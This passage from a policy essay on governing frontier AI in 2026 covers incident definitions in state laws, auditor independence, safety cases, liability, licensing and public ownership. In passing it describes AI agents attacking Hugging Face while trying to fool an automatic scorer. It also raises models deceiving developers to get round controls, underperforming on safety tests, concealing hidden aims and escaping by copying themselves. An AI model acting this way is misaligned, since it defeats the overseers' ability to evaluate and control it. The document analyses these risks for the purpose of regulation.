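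The definition of an incident causes a further problem. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers must report four kinds of event:

- Someone interferes with or steals a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.
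- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and is not known to have caused close to $1 billion in damage. Only the rule about deception could have covered it, and OpenAI could have argued that its agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer rather than the company. California's law, which was in force at the time, uses a very similar definition. Developers might therefore have had no clear duty to report the most serious AI incident of the year.

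The thresholds spare developers from reporting trivial faults, but they also exclude near misses, which can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. The EU defines risk more broadly, to include disruption to infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits. From 2028, frontier model developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will see unredacted documents, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the findings.

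The audit covers compliance with the Act, which mainly requires each company to write a safety framework and follow it. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a company that followed a weak framework, so a clean report doesn't show that the company's models are safe. The audit still has some value, because somebody checks whether the company keeps its published promises.

The company also chooses its auditor, so an auditor known for difficult questions may lose business. An experiment in India suggests that this matters a great deal. Factories in Gujarat used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues instead gave some factories a randomly chosen auditor, paid from a common fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit,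 and the factories then polluted less. Independence is more important for an AI auditor, because the risk from a frontier model is harder to recheck than pollution and fewer people could detect a generous report.

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) called this danger "evaluator shopping" and suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. A draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress a few months later omitted these safeguards. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves, with no licence or minimum standards.

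California's approach is voluntary. From 1 January 2027 a new law will set up independent organisations to assess AI systems, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes them as "super-auditors" that can judge whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum. Their reviews come closer to assessing safety than the Illinois audit does, but a developer that expects a bad result does not have to request one.

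### Making the developer prove safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people. Operators had to identify what could go wrong on their own platform and show that they had dealt with it, rather than just meet a list of rules. This approach suits AI because a developer knows more about its model than a regulator does, and new models can fail in ways that no existing rule covers.

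In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments that a developer could use in a safety case. Each has a weak point:

| Argument | Weak point |
|---|---|
| The model is not able to cause a catastrophe | It may have underperformed on the tests |
| The safeguards would stop it | Several safeguards may share a flaw |
| It would not cause harm even though it could | Inspectors can't yet show that a model has no dangerous objective |
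| Trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe | Someone has to show that the advisers are trustworthy |

Writing the argument down at least shows which assumption lacks evidence. The regulator can then refuse to allow the use or ask for a safeguard that doesn't depend on that assumption.

Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found serious errors in the aircraft's safety case and blamed them largely on a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades. An AI developer that has spent billions on a model has a stronger motive to conclude that the model is safe anyway. Regulators could counter this by paying a separate team to argue that the model is unsafe.

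A safety case matters most when a developer needs a licence, because doubts then keep the model off the market. But the standard for granting a licence is hard to set. If the authority demands proof that a general-purpose agent will never cause a catastrophe, it will never issue a licence, which amounts to a moratorium. A licence based on tests that a deceptive model could pass will reassure people without good reason. The authority could avoid both problems by licensing narrower uses, such as an agent that can read a hospital's records but can't send anything outside the hospital.

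From January 2027, Illinois will bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This resembles licensing, but the company only has to identify itself, name its contacts and pay a fee, so the state has no opportunity to judge the model.

### Making the government prove danger

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would put the burden of proof on the government. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion of damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and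 no other federal agency could suspend a model.

According to Hashim, the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

Such limits could help prevent officials from using a power to stop AI models against companies they dislike. Washington had already forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. But requiring that a risk be imminent makes the power weakest when people know least about the risk. Even on 10 July, the day before agents attacked Hugging Face, the department could hardly have proved that $1 billion of damage was imminent. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches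 draft bill* notes that none of the recent AI incidents caused losses on that scale.

Anthropic's draft bill would also override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other leading developers had, but judged it weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has since told lawmakers that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it will rewrite that wording, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

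The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July, also requires an imminent catastrophic risk before a suspension. But the Commerce Secretary could order the suspension directly, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, announced changes that would preserve stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that her Republican co-author has not agreed to the new version, which would also require audits of recursive self-improvement.

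### Making the developer pay

Liability can make developers pay for harm after it happens, even if nobody knew how to prevent it. In a negligence case, the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is hard when nobody knows which precaution would have worked. Under strict liability, the victim need only show that the system caused the harm. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued in 2024 that courts should treat training and deploying frontier models as abnormally dangerous activities, which already carry strict liability. Blasting with explosives is one example.

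Strict liability still fails if the damage is more than the company can pay. Weil proposes charging developers more for smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage that no company could cover, which is an expected loss of $5 billion. It also has a 1 in 10 chance of a related accident that does $100 million of damage. If courts add punitive damages of $50 billion after the smaller accident, the developer's expected payment for the larger danger is also $5 billion (0.1 × $50 billion), so the developer has a reason to spend up to that much on precautions.

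The method depends on a court's estimate of that 1 in 1,000 chance, which could be badly wrong. A company might also be unable to pay $50 billion, or a catastrophe might come without a smaller accident first. American courts could also resist, because the Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in this example they are 500 times the compensation. Strict liability is therefore much more useful for harm that a company can pay for than for a catastrophe.

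Weil would also make developers carry insurance. An insurer that must pay for accidents has a reason to inspect the company and charge more for risky behaviour. The American nuclear industry has a system for accidents too expensive for one company to cover. Each operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion. A similar fund for AI would give each developer a reason to worry about the others' safety. But insurers set prices using records of past losses, and there are few for frontier AI. A flaw in one popular model could also produce thousands of claims at once. In 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from some business policies, so if a law made insurance compulsory, developers might not find anyone willing to sell it.

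Europe is moving towards strict liability for ordinary harm. By 9 December 2026, EU countries must adopt new rules on defective products that cover software, including AI. If a victim shows that a product was probably defective, or that the defect probably caused the harm, but the technology is too complex for them to prove it, a court may presume it. The company then has to disprove it, so it can't benefit from its model being hard to explain. But only individuals can claim, for losses such as injury or damage to private property, so the rules would not have helped Hugging Face. Two American bills described by Crowell & Moring would let victims sue the developers and operators of agents that hack them.

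### What binds developers in December 2026

The EU has the strongest binding rules for frontier models. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect their models from theft. The AI Omnibus did not postpone these duties. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It can also restrict or withdraw a model, and can require safeguards if an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern. The Commission does not have to show that the damage is imminent, so it can act on weaker evidence than Anthropic's draft bill would require.

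American rules are a mixture of state laws, promises and proposals:

| Measure | Status | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Similar, with 72-hour incident reports |
| Illinois's safety act | Binding in stages from January 2027 | Similar, with yearly audits from 2028 |
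| California's assessment scheme | Law from January 2027, but voluntary | Outside assessment for developers that want it |
| White House accord | Promise | Internal controls and outside auditors |
| Embedded evaluators | Promise by Anthropic and OpenAI | Employee-like access for outsiders |
| FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft | Proposals | Evaluations, and a federal power to suspend models |

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. Illinois can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about half an hour. The laws therefore depend largely on publicity and on companies not wanting to be caught in a false statement.

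New York may be able to tighten its rules without new legislation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's financial regulator will have broad authority to write and enforce them.

Companies' voluntary commitments may produce better evidence than the laws do. METR's staff inside Anthropic can see far more than a published framework reveals, but Anthropic could end the arrangement and no regulator could stop it. The White House accord, which the leaders of six companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta signed with President Trump in September, is also voluntary. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" in the industry.

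### Which duties survive

A legal duty can work even when a complete explanation of an AI system is impossible, as long as an outsider can detect a breach without such an explanation. If a lender says it refused a loan because of a missed payment, a court can rerun the model without the missed payment to check whether the decision changes. A regulator can plant errors to see whether human reviewers catch them. A victim can show that an AI agent broke into a server without knowing why the agent did so.

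A legal duty is empty if only someone who understood the model could tell whether a company had complied. A bank ordered to give the general reasons behind a language model's judgement could send every customer a convincing letter, and nobody could show that the letters were false. A rule that an official must "understand" an AI agent before approving its actions would have the same problem. So would a certificate that a model has no hidden objective, unless inspectors know how often their methods detect one when it exists.

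Reports and liability come too late to prevent a catastrophe, so the law has to act on evidence gathered beforehand. That evidence will often be inconclusive, so the law needs to settle in advance whether a developer may release a model anyway. The laws in California, New York and Illinois leave that decision largely to the developer. A company could publish an honest report saying it could not rule out a catastrophe and still release the model, provided it had followed its own framework.

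## Would public ownership make AI easier to control?

If the government owned an AI developer, public officials could decide whether to release a model that nobody could show to be safe. They could also read the company's internal records at any time. If the government owned all the shares, there would be no other investors pressing for profit.

Public ownership would not solve the technical problems. A model's weights would be just as hard to interpret after a takeover. Developers in other countries would continue their work, and nobody could recall open-weight models that people had already downloaded. Access to records may also help less than it seems to. OpenAI had all its own records in July 2026 and still took nine days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. A government can sometimes stop a model without owning it, as the US government did in June when it made Anthropic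 suspend its most advanced models. The case for public ownership therefore depends largely on whether public owners would make safer decisions.

### Cuts that a contract cannot forbid

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) sets out an economic theory of when a government should provide a service itself. Its main example is prisons. A contract with a private prison can specify many things, but it is what economists call incomplete, because it can't anticipate every way of saving money on guards. The prison's owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. The theory also covers regulated companies, because regulations are incomplete in the same way.

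Suppose the rules tell AI developers to investigate odd test results "adequately". The owner-manager of a private developer could save $10 million by shortening an investigation, but the public would lose safety worth $30 million. The government can see that the shorter investigation is worse but couldn't prove in court that it is inadequate. The owner therefore makes the cut and gains $10 million, while society suffers a net loss of $20 million. A manager employed by the state would need the government's permission, and the government would refuse because it counts the public's loss as well as the savings.

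The basic version of the theory excludes cuts that do more damage than they save, although Hart and colleagues say such cuts are easy to analyse. Even with those cuts excluded, a private owner cuts too much, because the owner keeps the savings and the public bears the loss of quality. In the example, the government could pay the owner between 10 and 30 not to cut the investigation, but that would reward owners for finding dangerous ways to save money.

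Public managers also have less reason to make improvements. Suppose a manager could invent a better way to monitor agents that would be worth 10 to the public and take effort the manager values at 4. In the theory, a private owner bargains with the government over the price and gets half the improvement's value, which is 5, so the effort is worthwhile. A public employee has less bargaining power, because the government could replace them and still use part of the idea. If the government could get 40% of the benefit that way, the employee can bargain only over the remaining 6 and gets half of that, which is 3 and too little to justify the effort.

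| Decision | Net value to society | Private owner's net gain | Public employee's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten the investigation | −20 | 10 | None, because the government refuses |
| Invent better monitoring | 6 | 1 | −1 |

Hart and colleagues conclude that public ownership is clearly better only if cost-cutting does a lot of damage and either improvements matter little or public employees have nearly as much reason to make them as private owners do.

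### How well the theory fits opaque AI

Frontier AI seems to meet the first condition. Nobody can list every form of unsafe conduct in a contract, and competition gives companies a reason to shorten their tests. The second condition is more doubtful, because controlling more capable systems will probably take methods that nobody has invented yet. A public laboratory that avoided dangerous cuts but was slow to invent such methods might be no safer. The theory measures incentives in money, however, and some researchers may care more about preventing a disaster.

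A more serious difficulty is that the theory depends on the government seeing the damage, even if it can't prove it to a court. Public ownership doesn't help when the damage is hidden from everyone, as it may be with an opaque model. If a new training method taught a model to conceal its aims and nobody noticed, a public manager could propose the method in good faith and a careful official could approve it.

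The basic theory also assumes that the official who owns the service wants what is best for society. Hart and colleagues relax this assumption to consider corruption, which makes politicians too keen to privatise, and patronage, which makes them too keen to keep jobs in the public sector. With AI, an official might also want to beat another country. If officials valued the advantage over China from an earlier release at 40, they would approve the shorter investigation despite losing 30 in safety. President Trump's rejection of a slowdown suggests this is a real possibility.

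### Public owners and environmental law

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compared how well public and private owners obey the same American laws. It examined about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and about 4,300 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. It adjusted for differences such as a facility's size or water source, its state, and local poverty and unemployment.

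Public owners did worse than private owners on every measure. Their power plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely to break air pollution rules and about 20% more likely to be classed as high-priority violators, a status for serious and often persistent breaches. Public water utilities committed about 14% more health violations and 29% more violations of the rules on testing and reporting. Most facilities obeyed the air rules, so the differences in air violations were only about one percentage point.

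Regulators were also about 20% less likely to fine public power plants and hospitals than private ones for breaking the air rules. Two other measures of punishment were lower for public facilities too, but those differences were small and not statistically significant.

Konisky and Teodoro attribute these results to the politics of public agencies. A private company can often pass the cost of obeying a rule on to its customers, while a public agency may have to persuade politicians to raise the money. A fine on a public agency falls on the same public that the regulator is supposed to protect, and no regulator can credibly threaten to close a town's only water supplier. Agencies can also ask their political allies to change the law. After the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico Dam, which conflicted with the Endangered Species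 Act, Congress exempted the dam.

The study doesn't prove that public ownership caused the violations, because ownership wasn't randomly assigned and public facilities may have harder jobs in ways the data missed. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large air polluter, the difference in compliance was no longer statistically significant. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) quotes Konisky cautioning that privatisation is "not the only solution". He also suggested giving public agencies more help and stronger incentives to comply.

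Some of the explanation would not apply to AI. Most of the public power plants and water utilities belonged to local governments, whereas a national AI laboratory might get money much more easily. But a regulator would probably find it even harder to punish a laboratory the president considered vital to national security than to fine a town's waterworks. The largest difference in the study, in testing and reporting, is also the most relevant to AI, because these are among the main duties frontier AI laws impose.

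### Nuclear plants that had to make a profit

Evidence from nuclear power casts some doubt on the idea that seeking profit makes a dangerous industry less safe. Around 2000, price-regulated American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to companies that charged market prices for electricity. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

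*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared changes in safety at reactors that utilities sold with changes at those they kept. If unsafe events fell from ten a year to six at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the others, for example, this method would attribute a reduction of two to the sales. The study covered unplanned changes in power, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. It found that safety improved after the sales, or at least did not get worse, even though the reactors were producing more electricity.

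Hausman suggests that the new owners had a strong reason to prevent accidents, because a reactor that shuts down stops earning money. Utilities with regulated prices could pass more of their costs on to customers, so they stood to lose less from a shutdown.

However, Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalyzed unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they saw as errors in the data and method. They found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply the same year. The disagreement is about whether the sales made reactors safer, but neither study found that they made reactors more dangerous.

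This evidence is more about market prices than state ownership, because most of the utilities were also private companies. Hausman also warns that the result depends on a strict regulator that can shut down unsafe plants, and that the data can't measure the risk of a catastrophe. AI developers don't face the same pressure. OpenAI lost work on its models after the July attack, but it decided for itself when to stop them. If a government wanted AI companies to respond to incidents as reactor owners do, it could make shutdowns compulsory without owning the companies.

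### From state-owned nuclear fuel to private ownership

The history of nuclear fuel shows how a government can give up ownership of a dangerous material and still control it. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the US Congress acknowledged that the field involved "unknown factors". The Act put the technology under a five-member Atomic Energy Commission, giving the government what *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) calls a virtual monopoly.

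In 1954, partly because it feared falling behind the Soviet Union, Congress allowed private companies to build and run nuclear reactors under licence. The government still owned the fuel and lent it to the companies. A company needed one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. To get the first, it had to give "reasonable assurance" that the reactor would not put the public at undue risk. The Atomic Energy Commission could then investigate any remaining safety questions while the company built the plant.

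Congress ended state ownership of nuclear fuel in 1964. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called this the most significant change to US atomic energy law in ten years. But the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 88-489* (1964) kept a programme of government control over nuclear material "whether owned by the Government or others". From mid-1973, the fuel in power reactors had to be privately owned. Companies therefore needed licences whether they or the state owned the fuel.

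Supporters of public ownership can reply that AI in 2026 is more like nuclear energy in 1946 than in 1964. By the time the government allowed private ownership of nuclear fuel in 1964, it had 18 more years of experience, including with its own test reactors. This is a good argument for temporary public ownership while people learn how a technology fails. But the nuclear example supports licensing in the long run, at least for a material that inspectors can count.

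The state was not always more cautious than private companies, either. By 1956 several power companies had announced plans for nuclear reactors, but most were hesitant because of the cost, technical uncertainties and risk of accidents. Two Democratic members of Congress proposed ordering the Atomic Energy Commission to build six pilot plants itself, to develop nuclear electricity "at the maximum possible rate". Congress narrowly rejected the bill.

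### When the owner is also the regulator

The Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and protected the public from its dangers. Walker and Wellock conclude that a single agency could not combine these jobs, and that the Commission lost credibility on safety because it put weapons and promotion first. For example, it let a group of electricity companies build an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie despite the reservations of its own expert safety committee.

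The state was not going to own that reactor, so promoting an industry can create a conflict of interest even without public ownership. In 1974 Congress divided the Commission's work between two agencies. One took over developing nuclear power, and the other, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, became the safety regulator (Rothwell, 1992, *Can Nuclear Power Compete*).

The government left serious damage where it was both owner and regulator. It produced plutonium for nuclear weapons at Hanford in Washington State, and the site still holds tens of millions of gallons of radioactive waste in underground tanks, some of which have leaked. A private owner working under the same wartime pressure and secrecy might have done no better, but Hanford had no independent regulator to object.

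A government that owned part of an AI company would also lose money by enforcing the rules. If a suspension cut OpenAI's value by a tenth from its March valuation of about $852 billion, a government with a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion, and one with a 50% stake would lose about $43 billion. The government might be a customer as well, and a defence ministry that relied on a model would not want a regulator to switch it off.

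Kalash warns that a state with such a stake may become less willing to investigate the company or make it compete. His proposed firewalls would keep the shares away from any ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI. The government would buy AI through open tenders. The company would get no exemption from liability, competition law or safety rules, and no guarantee of rescue if it failed.

These rules would protect the regulator from the owner, but only by keeping the shares passive. If the shares carried real power, the officials who voted them would have to consider safety, and the conflict of interest would return. The company would then still need a regulator those officials could not overrule.

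### Whether anyone can own an advanced AI

In *Unownability of AI*, Yampolskiy argues that neither a company nor a state can own an advanced AI. To own something intangible, he says, people must show that they control it. Controlling an AI requires understanding and predicting its decisions, which he thinks people can't do once it reaches human level. He concludes that ownership is "difficult if not impossible" to establish. Ownership matters to him because people need to know who owns a system to hold someone responsible for its failures.

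The argument uses "control" to mean both deciding what happens to something and directing what it does. Legal ownership doesn't require control over everything the owned thing does. A dog's owner has the right to decide who keeps it and whether to sell it, but may be unable to stop it chasing a cat. A developer likewise has legal rights over its model's weights and can copy or delete them on its own computers, even if it can't predict what the model will write.

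The law also holds people responsible for things they can't fully control. Someone who keeps a tiger in England or America will usually have to pay for the injuries it causes, even if they took every reasonable precaution. Employers usually have to pay for harm their employees do in the course of their work, even when the employees disobey instructions. Both are liable because they chose to keep the animal or employ the person.

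A company's owners are also not always responsible for the harm it causes. If a company causes more damage than it can pay for, its shareholders normally lose only what they invested. A government that bought shares in an AI developer would not automatically have to compensate the developer's victims. Full nationalisation could even make it harder for victims to claim compensation, because in America people can sue the federal government only where it has agreed to let them.

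Yampolskiy also points out that thieves can copy a model and disguise it, and that a system that keeps rewriting itself may no longer match any description of what its owner lost. Both make ownership harder to prove, but people still own things that are easy to steal, and a company remains the same company after replacing all its staff. He argues that legal personhood would complicate ownership, yet companies are legal persons and have owners. He also says that if an AI became conscious, owning it might be a form of slavery, but that moral objection would apply whether or not anyone could control the AI.

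His argument is strongest for an AI that has escaped. Under traditional common law, a person who catches a wild animal stops owning it once it escapes and returns to its natural freedom. An agent that had copied itself to computers around the world would be in a similar position, because its former owner could not recover it or keep others from using it. Courts could still make the developer pay for the harm it caused. A state that nationalised the developer at that point would gain legal title to the agent but no power over the copies.

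### Which failures each kind of ownership would address

The main forms of public ownership would deal with different problems:

| Form of ownership | Failure it could address | Failure it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Small stake without votes | None directly, though the public would share in the profits | Managers could still take dangerous risks |
| Half the votes | The board knowingly approves a dangerous project | Nobody tells the board about the danger |
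| Public developer alongside private ones | Officials lack experience of building frontier models | Private developers could still take dangerous risks |
| Full nationalisation | Private owners profit from risks to the public | Nobody notices the danger, or the government ignores it |

A small stake could do more if the government attached conditions to it. Kalash suggests that when companies receive public money or computing power, governments could require them to deposit safety documents with a third party. Investigators could then read the documents even if the company failed or refused to cooperate. The government could get the same protection without owning shares by making the deposit a condition of a grant.

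Holding half the votes would help the government only if its directors learned of a danger in time, so it would also need people inside the company who could report problems directly to those directors.

A public developer could give the government those people. Its engineers would know from their own work which tests companies tend to skip and which results deserve investigation, and some could later inspect private laboratories. The Atomic Energy Commission got some of its early knowledge of reactor safety this way, although its test reactors left important questions unanswered. A public laboratory could also publish safety research that a private company might keep secret. But its engineers would learn most by training models near the frontier, which would add one more developer to the race.

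Full nationalisation would give the government the most power. If it took over every frontier developer in the country, it could end the race between them and set a single pace of development, though developers abroad would still compete. But it would also lose the check that rival companies and outside regulators provide, since it would both build the models and judge whether they were safe.
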